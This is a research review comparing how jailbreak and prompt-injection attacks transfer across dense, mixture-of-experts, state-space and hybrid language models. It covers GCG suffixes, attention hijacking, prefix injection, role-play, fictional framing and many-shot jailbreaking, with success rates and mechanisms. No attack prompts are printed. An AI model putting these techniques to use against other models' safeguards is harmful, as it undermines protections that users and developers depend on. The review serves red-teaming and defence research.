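Most of the decline within the Qwen family occurs between two dense models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B. The single-task rate falls by 36.6 percentage points between them, then by only 0.3 points from Qwen3-32B to the 235-billion-parameter MoE model. For universal injections, the two drops are 11.5 and 6.4 points. Sparsity can't explain the first drop, and it may not explain the second, because the MoE model also has about seven times as many total parameters as Qwen3-32B.

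Hofer and colleagues read the pattern as a gradual decline with scale, and size could explain it. But the first step away from the source model differs from later ones, because on any other model, even one of the same size, a suffix would lose whatever part of its fit was specific to Qwen3-4B. The comparison includes only one other dense Qwen model, so it can't separate this loss from an effect of size.

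Training matters at least as much as sparsity in these figures. The Thinking model has the same size and expert layers as the other 235-billion-parameter model, but its developer trained it to reason at length. Its rates are 2.7 and 7.3 points lower, which are larger differences than the corresponding ones between the dense 32-billion-parameter model and the MoE model.

All of these gaps are uncertain. The universal figures come from at most four injections, one from each run of the search. If all 80 pairings of a task combination with a search run were independent trials, the 95% interval for the 6.4-point gap between Qwen3-32B and the MoE model would run from about −8 to 21 points. The interval is probably wider for universal injections, because the same few strings recur across the pairings.

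Selecting injections that had worked on the source model also affects the comparison. Without this selection, GCG succeeded on Qwen3-4B 23.0% of the time with single-task injections and 24.1% with universal ones, across all 80 combinations in the main experiment. The selected injections did much better, partly because they were more effective and perhaps partly by chance. If Hofer and colleagues chose them using the same runs that produced the 61.3% and 47.5%, a second test on Qwen3-4B would also show some of the apparent drop seen on Qwen3-32B.

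The table also lacks a baseline for each target. Because the attacker's goal appears in plain language, an agent may obey it without any optimized tokens. On Qwen3-4B, a direct instruction succeeded about 25% of the time in the messaging tasks and 20% in the banking tasks, but almost never in the other two settings. Larger Qwen models may obey planted instructions more or less often. Without those baselines, the 24 to 36% success rates on Qwen3-32B and the standard MoE model can't be attributed to the optimized tokens.

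The Qwen3 family allows a better test of sparsity because it includes an MoE model that uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token. Sending the same injections to this model and to the dense Qwen3-32B would hold total size nearly constant while varying whether the model has expert layers. Building injections on the MoE model and sending them to the dense one would show whether transfer is equal in both directions. It was not equal for the image classifiers that Mahmood and colleagues compared. Neither test would cover suffixes that target the router.

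### Family as a predictor of transfer

Success rates drop sharply outside the Qwen family. The lowest rate on a Qwen target is 21.7%, while the highest on any other target is 7.7%, for universal injections on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hofer and colleagues conclude that the drop is specific to the family and not purely due to scale. They suggest that Gemini may share more exploitable structure with Qwen than the other commercial models do, but they don't test this.

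The four outside models come from different families than Qwen3-4B. They are also commercial models with their own safety training, and they don't use Qwen's tokenizer. An optimized string can fail even on its source model, because converting its tokens to text and tokenizing that text again may produce different tokens. Hofer and colleagues discarded candidates that changed in this way, but they checked only with Qwen's tokenizer.

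GPT-5 also often requested more details from the user where a smaller model would have acted. This behavior would protect a model of any architecture against an injection that depends on the agent acting alone. A small, open, dense model from another family would have been a useful control. Hofer and colleagues attacked one such model directly, Google's Gemma3-4B, but did not include it among the seven transfer targets.

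Earlier work on jailbreak suffixes shows that model family is an imperfect guide to transfer. Meade and colleagues' suffixes failed to transfer between two sizes of Llama 2, while Zou and colleagues' transferred from Vicuna to the GPT models. Shared training data may explain the second result, but the two Llama 2 models also share data, so shared data doesn't guarantee transfer.

Even so, a model's family currently predicts suffix transfer better than whether the model is dense or MoE. On Qwen's MoE models, suffixes kept most of the success they had on the dense Qwen model, but they kept almost none outside the family. A public red-teaming competition cited by Hofer and colleagues is consistent with this. Its organizers, Dziemian and colleagues, reported 95 attacks that succeeded against Qwen but failed on every closed model. However, the family label combines tokenizer, data and training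 recipe, and similarity between two models' internal activations may predict transfer better.

The low transfer rates outside the family were also measured with only one attack method and one source model. Hofer and colleagues acknowledge that optimizing on several source models at once might raise the rates. They also cite Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, whose gradient-free search produces suffixes that transfer to closed models with different tokenizers. Better attacks may therefore reveal more shared vulnerability, as they did for vision transformers.

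An attacker who can query a model doesn't need transfer. Hofer and colleagues also tested GPT-5 with a second method, in which another language model writes injections and revises them after seeing the target's replies. Its average success rate was below 5%, but the universal version succeeded at least once on 30% of the task combinations when given four separate attempts. In the same experiment, the suffix-style injections carried over from the small open models succeeded less than 1% of the time, so their failure was weak evidence of how well GPT-5 would resist a direct attack.

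### How strong suffixes use attention

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) offer a clue to why some suffixes work so well. They used GCG to build 1,200 suffixes on Gemma2-2B, a small dense transformer, each for a single harmful request, and then paired the suffixes with 741 requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60%. They call a suffix more universal the more requests it works on, but this applies to requests put to one model and doesn't measure success on other models.

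To find out how the suffixes work, Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention from the suffix to one group of later tokens at a time. The connection to the chat-template tokens just before the model's reply mattered far more than the others, and blocking it made nearly all of the jailbreaks fail. Blocking it still stopped most of them when the researchers had already written an agreeing opening into the reply, so the suffix does more than make the model begin by agreeing.

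The reverse test used 300 pairs of a failed and a successful attack on the same request. Copying the attention output at the template tokens from the successful attack into the failed one made the failed attack succeed in most pairs. Much of the attack's effect therefore depends on a few tokens at the end of the prompt.

To measure how strongly a suffix influences those tokens, Ben-Tov and colleagues split the attention output at the last position before the reply into contributions from earlier tokens. If Y_i is the vector contributed by token i and Y is the sum of all contributions, then a group of tokens T has the dominance score

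D_T = ⟨Σ_(i in T) Y_i, Y⟩ / ‖Y‖²

The angle brackets denote a dot product. The scores of groups that together cover the whole prompt add up to 1, so a suffix with a score near 1 accounts for almost the entire attention output in that layer.

GCG suffixes had at least 1.5 times the dominance of the other kinds of suffix tested, which included random text, formatting instructions and a handwritten jailbreak. In one example, the contribution of the harmful request began to fade after layer 7, and the suffix dominated after layer 15. More universal suffixes were also more dominant, and further experiments suggest this link is causal. Steering the search towards dominance made suffixes up to five times as universal, and suppressing dominance inside the model at least halved the attack's success with little loss of the model's usefulness.

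The main analysis used Gemma2-2B, with some of the tests repeated on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B. All three are dense transformers.

### What the attention finding predicts for other designs

An MoE transformer still has attention layers, so a suffix should be able to dominate the last template tokens there too. The Qwen results are consistent with this but don't test it, because Hofer and colleagues did not measure dominance and their injections also contain a plain instruction. In gpt-oss, the attention layers with a 128-token window may even favour the suffix, since the window would normally include a short suffix but might exclude the start of a long request.

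Read strictly, the finding implies that suffixes shouldn't work on an SSM at all, because it has no attention for them to dominate. A looser reading is that a suffix needs to dominate whatever carries information to the end of the prompt. In an SSM, this is the recurrent state. That state is also a sum of one contribution per token, so researchers could calculate a version of the dominance score for each recurrent layer.

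State decay in an SSM both helps and hinders the attacker. Each suffix token multiplies the request's contribution to the state by another factor A_t, which determines how much of the old state is kept. If those factors averaged 0.95, a 20-token suffix would reduce the request's contribution to about 36% of its original size without any optimization. But a suffix that erased the request from the state would leave the model unable to answer it. In a transformer, the suffix can dominate the template tokens while the request stays in the cache, available to the reply. An SSM suffix has to weaken the refusal while leaving the content of the request intact in the same fixed-size state.

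Under both readings, a suffix optimized on a transformer is unlikely to work if carried over unchanged to an SSM. Such a suffix gains its influence from keys that match the queries of one particular model. An SSM has no keys or queries of that kind, so the suffix has no obvious way to dominate the SSM's state. The readings differ on whether a new search on the SSM itself should succeed.

### Suffixes optimized directly on an SSM

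A new suffix search can succeed against a recurrent model. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, ran GCG on Falcon-Mamba-7B, a safety-trained state-space model. The fast code usually used to run such models can't supply gradients, but a slower version of the same calculation can, so the fast code doesn't protect a model with open weights. With a separate suffix for each of 100 harmful requests, the attack success rate was 22%. The same search reached 41% on Mistral-7B, a dense transformer.

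| Model | Architecture | Plain requests | With suffix, Llama Guard as judge | With suffix, ShieldGemma as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | SSM | 10.5% | 22% | 15% |
| Mistral-7B | Dense | 26.5% | 41% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dense | 2.5% | 0% | Not reported |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Dense | Not reported | 6.7% | Not reported |

With the suffixes added, Falcon-Mamba (the SSM) complied about half as often as Mistral (the transformer), but most of this difference seems to exist before the attacker adds anything. Mistral complied with 26.5% of plain harmful requests, compared with 10.5% for Falcon-Mamba. Subtracting these baselines leaves a gain of 14.5 points for Mistral and 11.5 for Falcon-Mamba. The subtraction is approximate because the plain rates come from a different set of 200 prompts.

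The gap also depends on which judge scores the replies. It is 19 points with Llama Guard and 1 point with ShieldGemma, both language models trained to recognize unsafe content. GCG pushes the model to open its reply with agreement, and Bosco and Srinivasan recognize that a judge might count that opening alone as compliance. They compared the judges with two human raters on 97 replies from Falcon-Mamba. Llama Guard's verdicts matched the raters' in 94.8% of cases, and all five of its errors were safe replies that it had counted as successful attacks. ShieldGemma erred in the other direction, missing 10 replies that the raters considered compliant. If the same tendencies hold for replies to suffixes, the true success rates lie between the two columns. The raters checked only Falcon-Mamba's replies, so the comparison can't show whether the judges make the same errors on Mistral's.

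The rates for the dense models run from 0% on Llama-3.1-8B to 41% on Mistral, and Falcon-Mamba's rate falls within that range. Bosco and Srinivasan attribute Llama's resistance to heavier safety training, which would affect an SSM in the same way. A test with 100 prompts can't produce the 6.7% rate for Qwen2.5-7B, so at least one of these tests must have used a different number of prompts.

Falcon-Mamba's attack success rate can also go well above 22%. Bosco and Srinivasan report a rate of 97.5% with another optimized suffix, which they found without gradients. They don't explain why it did so much better than the gradient-based search. They write in one appendix that they had not adapted GCG to the SSM, but another appendix gives the results of doing so. These problems make the exact rates less reliable, but both experiments indicate that optimized suffixes can work on a model without attention.

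Bosco and Srinivasan built each suffix on the model they attacked and did not test it on another. Their results therefore show that the method transfers from transformers to an SSM, but not whether a given suffix does. Hofer and colleagues did test injections across models, but they do not identify any of their targets as recurrent or hybrid. Neither paper reports how often a suffix optimized on a transformer also works on an SSM or hybrid.

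The experiment would be simple to run with existing models. Researchers could take suffixes that succeed on Mistral-7B and send them, as text, to Falcon-Mamba, to a hybrid such as Zamba2-7B and, as a control, to a dense transformer from a third developer. Testing more suffixes would make a negative result more conclusive. If none of 100 suffixes worked on Falcon-Mamba, the 95% confidence interval for the true transfer rate would still extend to 3.7%.

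## Testing whether written jailbreaks carry over

Written jailbreaks should depend less on architecture than optimized suffixes do, because people choose the words for their meaning rather than optimizing them against one model's weights. These attacks rely on abilities that developers want every chat model to have. Prefix injection tells the model to open its reply with an agreeing phrase, persona role-play asks it to answer as a character, and fictional framing places the request inside a story. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives two reasons why such attacks work, neither of which depends on how a model's layers mix information between tokens. A model's training to follow instructions can conflict with its training to refuse, and a model may understand a request in a form that its safety training never covered, such as a cipher.

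A recurrent model has to keep both the framing and the request in its fixed-size state until it replies. But these prompts are usually short, so they should strain recall much less than a many-shot jailbreak does.

Most tests of written jailbreaks send the same prompts to every model to see how each handles existing attacks. These tests usually involve no source model, so evaluators can compare attack success rates across models but can't measure transfer rates in the strict sense. Other tests adapt the attack to each target, for example by having a second model rewrite the prompt after each refusal, to see how well the target would resist a persistent attacker.

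### Prefix injection on five models

Bosco and Srinivasan ran the same prefix injection attack on models with four kinds of architecture, then tested a defence against it. The table adds 95% Wilson confidence intervals. The rates for plain requests come from separate experiments.

| Model | Architecture | Plain requests | Prefix injection | Prompts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | SSM | 10.5% | 98.0% | 200 | 95.0–99.2% |
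| Mistral-7B | Dense | 26.5% | 98.0% | 100 | 93.0–99.4% |
| RWKV-6 | Recurrent | 3.0% | 47.5% | 40 | 32.9–62.5% |
| Zamba2-7B | Hybrid | 8.9% | 31.7% | 100 | 23.4–41.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dense | 2.5% | 25.0% | 100 | 17.5–34.3% |

The two dense transformers, Llama and Mistral, differ by 73 percentage points, while Mistral and Falcon-Mamba, the SSM, have the same rate. Much of the spread must therefore come from something other than the choice between attention and recurrence. Safety training is the obvious candidate, since Llama also complied with the fewest plain requests. Falcon-Mamba looked safer than Mistral on plain requests and against optimized suffixes, but not under prefix injection.

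The figures in the middle of the table are less certain. With only 40 prompts, RWKV-6's interval overlaps Zamba2's, which overlaps Llama's. The Zamba2 figure also can't come from 100 prompts scored once each, because 31.7% of 100 is not a whole number.

All five rates depend on Llama Guard's verdicts. The success rate on Falcon-Mamba was 98.0% with Llama Guard as the judge, 96.0% with a judge built on Mistral-7B, and 78.0% with ShieldGemma. Bosco and Srinivasan limited the replies in this comparison to 64 tokens, so the agreeing opening that the attack asks for makes up a good part of the judged text. Longer replies would show more clearly how often the model goes on to give harmful content.

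Their main results include the other two written attacks only for Falcon-Mamba. Persona role-play succeeded on 81.5% of 200 prompts and fictional framing on 87.0%. An SSM can therefore be highly vulnerable to all three attacks, but the main results include no transformer rates to compare with these two.

Bosco and Srinivasan tested two existing defences on Falcon-Mamba, and the results support the idea that these attacks work through meaning. A perplexity filter, which rejects text that a language model finds improbable, did not change the success rate of any of the three attacks. SmoothLLM, which makes random changes to copies of a prompt and combines the results, lowered the success rate of fictional framing only from 87.0% to 86.5% and that of role-play from 81.5% to 72.0%. Prefix injection fell further, from 98.0% to 62.0%, so it may depend more on exact wording.

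### Dense and MoE models under the same prompts

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 open models from 13 families, using about 22,000 prompts and 56 jailbreak techniques. The three safest families each have a different design. OpenAI's gpt-oss models are MoE transformers, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next is a hybrid with expert layers, and Google's Gemma 3 is a dense transformer.

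The three safest individual models all have expert layers, but this is weak evidence that expert layers improve safety. Dense Gemma 3 models were safer than several MoE models, including Qwen3-235B-A22B. GLM-4.5-Air, an MoE model from 2025, was less safe than the dense Llama-3.1-8B, which is a year older. Li and colleagues conclude that the effect of MoE on safety remains unclear because the developers did not use comparable safety training.

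The ranking also reflects attacks other than written jailbreaks. For each dataset, Li and colleagues took each model's highest success rate under several added attacks. The strongest of these supplies the beginning of the model's reply, which only some interfaces allow. It raised average success by 34.6 points for models that reasoned before answering and by 41.4 points for models that answered directly. Adding readable text to the user's prompt raised average success by only 2.8 and 5.0 points, respectively. A model's place in the ranking therefore depends heavily on an attack that an ordinary chat user can't carry out.

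Li and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of expert layers when they compare the dense Qwen3-32B with the MoE model Qwen3-30B-A3B, which belongs to the same family and has almost the same total size. They tested both on SorryBench, one of the two datasets that supply the 56 techniques, without any of the added attacks.

| Model | Architecture | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
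| Qwen3-8B | Dense | 8.8% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Dense | 7.0% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MoE | 6.5% | 15.4% |

When the models answered directly, the dense 32-billion-parameter model and the MoE model differed by about half a point in their rates of unsafe replies. With reasoning on, the gap grew to 6.5 points, but the small dense model had almost the same rate as the MoE model, so the expert layers may not be the cause. Turning reasoning on changed the rates by more than either gap, partly because Li and colleagues count a reply as unsafe if its reasoning contains harmful content, even when the final answer doesn't.

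Retraining a model can change an attack's success rate far more than adding experts appears to. In July 2025 Alibaba released a reasoning version of Qwen3-30B-A3B with new post-training. In one test, Li and colleagues added a readable passage imitating the start of a model's reasoning to each request, using the same passages for every target model. The attack succeeded on 16.8% of SorryBench prompts with the original model and 2.0% with the newer one.

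Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) evaluated 121 models in *aiXamine* and found similarly small gaps between dense and MoE models within a family. Their jailbreak robustness score runs from 0 to 100 (higher is more resistant) and averages three tests. Two of them use the same attacks on every model, one with manipulative prompts and the other with requests written in ciphers. The third is PAIR, in which an attacker model rewrites the prompt for each target.

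Google's Gemma 4 scored 73.6 in its dense 31-billion-parameter version and 72.7 in its 26-billion-parameter MoE version. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model without experts scored 99.5, and two Qwen3.5 MoE models scored 99.2 and 98.7. All three Qwen3.5 models are hybrids, so comparing them shows the effect of expert layers in a hybrid, while comparing the Gemma models shows it in a transformer. Scores differ by less than one point within each family, but by about 26 points between the families.

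Scores vary widely among MoE models from different developers. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 51.8, a Llama 4 model with 16 experts scored 56.4, and the larger gpt-oss model scored 91.9. An MoE architecture is therefore a very weak predictor of how well a model resists known jailbreaks.

### Whether high scores reflect familiar attacks

If developers train their models on published jailbreaks, two models with different architectures may both score near 100 on a public test but differ in their vulnerability to attacks that the test leaves out.

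The results for individual techniques partly support this concern. Li and colleagues rank Gemma-3-27B's family among the three safest, yet one widely known role-play prompt worked on the model every time. Encoding requests in base64, a way of writing data as plain characters, made attacks 4.4 times as successful on the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next. Deniz and colleagues found an average gap of 47 points between a model's best and worst categories within a jailbreak test, the largest gap among the nine areas they measured. They compare current safety training to overfitting, in which a model learns the examples it has seen without learning the general rule.

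An attack's readability doesn't fully predict whether it carries over. Li and colleagues found that role-play, prompts that restrict how the model may reply, and ready-made GCG suffixes were among the most effective techniques across eight models from seven families. The finding extends to Qwen3-Next, a hybrid model, which suggests that some optimized suffixes can also work on a hybrid.

However, familiarity with fixed prompts can't fully explain the Qwen3.5 scores. Every Qwen3.5 model with at least 4 billion parameters averaged 98.6 or higher over three tests, so none could have scored below 95.8 on any one test, even with 100 on the other two. These models must also have resisted nearly all of the adapted PAIR attacks. But PAIR dates from 2023, and developers may have trained on prompts like the ones it produces.

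The same models gave very different results on new prompts. In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write jailbreaks for 169 combinations of attack type, kind of harm and setting. They first sent these prompts to each model as a shared set. They then made an adapted set for each open model by using its gradients to optimize the prompts against it.

| Qwen3.5 model | Experts | Robustness score, Deniz and colleagues | Shared prompts, Wu and colleagues | Adapted attacks, Wu and colleagues |
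|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | No | 54.5 | 10.4% | 28.2% |
| 4B | No | 98.6 | 19.2% | 52.4% |
| 9B | No | 98.8 | 35.4% | 71.6% |
| 27B | No | 99.5 | 15.8% | 45.0% |
| 35B-A3B | Yes | 98.7 | 11.6% | 33.2% |

The two evaluations differ even on which models are safest. The smallest model is by far the weakest in Deniz and colleagues' tests but the most resistant in Wu and colleagues'. The 9-billion-parameter model has a nearly perfect robustness score, yet it complied with more than a third of the new prompts before any optimization.

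Unfamiliar prompts may explain part of this, but the evaluations also differ in other ways. Wu and colleagues include misinformation and unsafe medical or financial advice, which a model may refuse less strictly than requests for help with serious crimes. Their main judge is given the reply but not the request. They usually cut replies off at 512 tokens, compared with 2,048 for Deniz and colleagues, so a model that reasons at length could be judged on unfinished reasoning. The disagreement makes it risky to compare a dense model's score from one evaluation with a hybrid's score from the other.

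In Wu and colleagues' results, expert layers have no consistent effect. The shared prompts worked on 24.1% of attempts with the dense Mistral-7B and 22.2% with Mixtral, an MoE model from the same developer. In the Qwen3.5 family, the MoE model's rate was 4.2 points lower than the rate for the 27-billion-parameter model without experts. With 169 prompts per model, the 95% interval for that gap runs from about −3 to 12 points. After the attacks were optimized against each target, Mixtral became more vulnerable than Mistral-7B, at 56.4% compared with 50.1%, while the Qwen3.5 MoE model remained safer than the one without experts.

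A shared set of prompts may also hide differences between models. Four models from Mistral AI, including Mixtral, fall within 2.3 points of one another on the shared prompts but differ by up to 13.1 points after optimization.

However, these adapted figures need independent replication before a team relies on them. Wu and colleagues ran two versions of the search on each model, and for 8 of the 11 models with 6 to 9 billion parameters, the two success rates differ by exactly 14.4 points. Separate tests on different models would be very unlikely to produce this pattern.

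### Prompts optimized on a dense model and sent to a hybrid

Wu and colleagues also measured transfer in the strict sense, by optimizing the written prompts on one dense transformer, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and sending the resulting text unchanged to other models. The optimization adds tokens at the front and changes some of the words that state the request but leaves the surrounding scenario as written, so the attacks are part written jailbreak and part optimized string.

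The main comparison has nine targets, including one hybrid, Qwen3.5-9B, but no open-weight MoE model. The table shows the six open targets. One version of the search favoured stable attacks, on which small changes have little effect. The other favoured sensitive attacks, where small changes can switch the response between refusal and compliance. The gains are differences from the rate before optimization.

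| Target | Architecture | Before optimization | Stable version (gain) | Sensitive version (gain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Dense | 24.1% | 35.7% (11.6) | 53.1% (29.0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dense | 21.4% | 34.1% (12.7) | 48.3% (26.9) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Dense | 18.8% | 31.5% (12.7) | 52.3% (33.5) |
| Yi-6B | Dense | 33.8% | 48.1% (14.3) | 64.5% (30.7) |
| Gemma-3-9B | Dense | 15.7% | 36.3% (20.6) | 51.5% (35.8) |
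| Qwen3.5-9B | Hybrid | 35.4% | 52.7% (17.3) | 68.5% (33.1) |

The hybrid has the highest transfer rates of all nine targets, but it was also the most vulnerable of these six before optimization. After subtracting that starting rate, its gains fall within the range for the dense models. Its recurrent layers evidently did not stop text optimized on a transformer from working.

This result comes from a single hybrid, and Alibaba made both it and the source model, so shared training data could have helped the attacks transfer. It is also uncertain which model one dense target was, because Deniz and colleagues list no 9-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. Without that target, the hybrid's gain from the stable version would be the largest in the table.

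The sensitive version transferred better to every target, but the stable version was generally stronger when Wu and colleagues optimized and tested attacks on the same model. An evaluator who keeps only the attacks that work best on the source model may therefore discard the ones most likely to transfer.

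## Testing whether many-shot jailbreaks carry over

The many-shot jailbreak is probably the attack developed on transformers that is most likely to work differently on a recurrent model, because the model has to compress a prompt of up to tens of thousands of tokens into its fixed-size state. No published study appears to have tested this. A prediction therefore has to combine results for the attack on other models with separate tests of how well recurrent models learn from examples.

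### How success grows with the number of examples

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) tested the attack on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. On Claude 2.0, prompts with five examples never elicited violent, deceptive or other harmful content, but prompts with 256 examples did so consistently. The success rate had not levelled off when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. About 128 examples were enough to make all five models give harmful answers to yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy.

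A success rate can stay near zero while an attack is already making progress. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a harmful answer, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to that answer. A lower NLL means a more likely answer. Averaged over many requests, it followed a power law:

NLL(n) = C n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples, C sets the curve's starting height, α sets how fast it falls, and K is the floor it approaches as n grows.

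In an invented case with a one-word answer, C = 6, α = 0.5 and K = 0, the harmful answer has a probability of 0.25% with one example, 22% with 16, 47% with 64 and 69% with 256. If safety training doubles C, the attacker needs 256 examples instead of 64 to reach 47%. If it halves α instead, the attacker needs 4,096. A floor of K = 1 would cap the probability at 37%, however long the prompt became.

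Anil and colleagues found that safety training mostly raised C and left α unchanged, so the attack needed more examples but still worked. They found the same when they trained models on harmless replies to many-shot attacks with up to ten examples, then tested them on attacks with up to 30.

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) got a better result by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 conversations, including many-shot attacks that end in an appropriate reply. With 48 examples in the prompt, the original model was highly vulnerable, but attacks almost never worked on the fine-tuned one. For prompts that elicit insults, the slope of the curve on logarithmic axes, which reflects α, went from −0.013 to 0.001. The training prompts contained up to 49 examples of harmful answers or 65 of insults, so the tests stayed within the lengths used in training. This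 may explain why they flattened the slope and Anil and colleagues did not.

The slope remained at −0.011 on one set of harmful questions, and Ackerman and Panickssery project that jailbreaks would return there at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. Meta released Llama 3.1 with a context window of 128,000 tokens, so such a prompt would fit, although they describe it as four times the model's window.

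More examples don't always help the attacker, even against transformers. *PANDAS* (2025) tested a stronger version of the attack on five open models of around 8 billion parameters and found that adding examples didn't consistently improve it. The paper suggests that small models retain less of a long text, or that their safety training included many-shot attacks of a particular length. If the attack's success rate levels off on a recurrent model, the model's fixed-size state is therefore only one possible reason.

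All three papers tested models released before mid-2025, so they are weak evidence of how current models would respond.

### What the attack requires of a model's memory

The attack relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without a change to its weights. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking*, a summary of the research for general readers, describes the attack as a special case of in-context learning. The main evidence is that performance on harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions, follows the same kind of power law as the attack.

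Anil and colleagues also showed that a simplified model of induction heads can produce such a curve. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier passage resembling the current one and copy what followed it. If the attack depends on them, a model without attention would need another way to do this.

But in-context learning may not require looking anything up. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, use an account in which the model infers what kind of task it faces. For each possible task θ, its belief after k examples is

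P(θ | examples) ∝ P(θ) × P(y_1 | x_1, θ) × … × P(y_k | x_k, θ)

where x_i is a request and y_i the answer shown. Suppose that there are only two possibilities, an assistant that complies and an assistant that refuses. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the evidence for compliance after n examples is

s_n = s_(n−1) + ℓ_n

where ℓ_n is the evidence from the latest example. On this account, the model needs to carry only one running total, which even a very small recurrent state could hold.

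If the state keeps a fraction a of the total at each example, and every example adds the same ℓ, forgetting keeps the total below ℓ / (1 − a). With ℓ = 0.5 and a = 0.95, the limit is 10. If the attack succeeds once the total reaches 8, it needs 16 examples without forgetting and 32 with it. If safety training has raised the threshold to 12, the attack needs 24 examples without forgetting and never succeeds with it. This toy model doesn't reproduce the power law, because its NLL falls too fast, but it shows that success could level off because the state decays rather than because it reaches its capacity.

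An experiment by Anil and colleagues suggests that the model infers something general from the examples rather than copying a similar one. For requests involving deception, examples from many other topics worked as well as examples of deception, while examples about discrimination alone failed. The model therefore doesn't need to find an example that resembles the attacker's request, so a small memory is less of an obstacle to the attack.

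### What to expect from mixture-of-experts models

An MoE transformer with full attention can attend to every example in its cache, so the power law should still hold. Its exponent, α, is harder to predict. Anil and colleagues found that α was larger in larger models of the Claude 2.0 family, but it is unclear whether α would depend on an MoE model's total or active parameter count. Running the attack on Qwen3-30B-A3B and on the dense Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B would show which dense model's curve the MoE model's curve resembles.

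### Evidence from recurrent models

Exact recall has a hard limit in a recurrent model. Zhan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Long-Context Limitations of State-Space Models via Context-Dependent Sparse Attention*, extend an earlier theorem about copying text to a task in which the model must reproduce a table of n random entries. To do so without error, the state needs at least

b ≥ n log₂|V|

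bits, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that is about 15 bits per entry. By the same reasoning, storing 256 examples of 100 tokens each, word for word, would take at most about 384,000 bits. A state of one million 16-bit numbers has 16 million. The bound therefore doesn't rule out remembering a whole many-shot prompt. How much of that capacity a model learns to use is a separate matter.

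In *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?*, Park, Park and colleagues (2024) found that small Mamba models are poor at looking up information in the prompt. They trained models from scratch on one task at a time. In one task, the prompt contained 32 pairs of random vectors, and the model had to return the partner of a given vector. Transformers succeeded easily and Mamba did not.

The same paper reports much better results on tasks where the examples share a rule. Mamba matched transformers at inferring linear functions and small neural networks from examples, and it outperformed them when 90% of the prompt was identical filler. A theoretical paper, *Mamba Can Learn Low-Dimensional Targets In-Context via Test-Time Feature Learning* (2025), proves that in a simplified setting Mamba needs about as many examples as a transformer to learn such a rule. The proof assumes that forgetting is negligible,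 the assumption most in doubt for a long attack prompt.

Results on language tasks are similar, at least for short prompts. In *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) gave pretrained models five examples of each of 27 tasks, including translation and naming a country's capital. Mamba-2.8B was about as accurate as transformers such as Pythia and close to the 7-billion-parameter Llama. Its accuracy also rose as they added examples.

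Recurrent models don't always learn rules easily, however. Park and colleagues also tested models on RegBench, which shows a model strings from an artificial language and tests whether it can continue a new one correctly. After the longer of two training runs, the transformer reached 98.9% and Mamba 87.8%. Compliance with harmful requests is presumably a simpler pattern than an artificial grammar, since the model can already comply and the examples only have to prompt it to do so. That should make the attack easier, but nobody has tested this on a recurrent model.

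Many-shot prompts may also be longer than any text a recurrent model saw in training, which complicates testing. In *How Well Can a Long Sequence Model Model Long Sequences?*, Huang (2024) used RULER, the long-text test, to compare three models with 2.7 billion parameters each and the same training data. The models were trained on texts about 2,000 tokens long.

| Prompt length | Mamba-2 | Hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention | Transformer |
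|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 38.5% | 39.1% | 46.6% |
| 2,000 tokens | 32.9% | 30.4% | 36.7% |
| 4,000 tokens | 13.0% | 12.9% | 0.3% |
| 8,000 tokens | 6.5% | 7.8% | 0.1% |
| 16,000 tokens | 0.1% | 3.5% | 0.0% |

Within the training length, the transformer is only moderately better. Beyond it, the transformer fails almost completely, while the other two decline more gradually. An evaluator who ran a many-shot attack on these models at 4,000 tokens might wrongly conclude that recurrence makes a model more vulnerable, because the transformer no longer works at that length.

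The decline in recurrent models may also be easy for a developer to remove. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, attribute it to states the model never encountered in training. They exposed models to a wider range of starting states for 500 additional training steps, about 0.1% of the original training budget. Models trained on texts of 2,000 tokens could then handle 128,000. If a recurrent model resists long attack prompts only because it breaks down on long text, this fix would remove that protection.

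### Hybrids and sparse attention

A hybrid can look up examples through its attention layers, and it may need very few such layers. Park and colleagues replaced the middle two of eight Mamba blocks with a pair that included attention, which greatly improved performance on the vector lookup task. A design with more attention nearly matched the transformer. On RegBench, their two hybrids beat both of the designs they combine, scoring at least 99.8% after either training run. A hybrid could therefore be at least as vulnerable to many-shot jailbreaks as a transformer.

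Attention layers don't guarantee good recall, though. Huang's hybrid did slightly worse than pure Mamba-2 at the training length, and Zeng, Feng and Chen showed that attention in a hybrid can depend on what the recurrent layers pass to it. So the share of attention layers alone probably won't predict how fast the attack improves with more examples.

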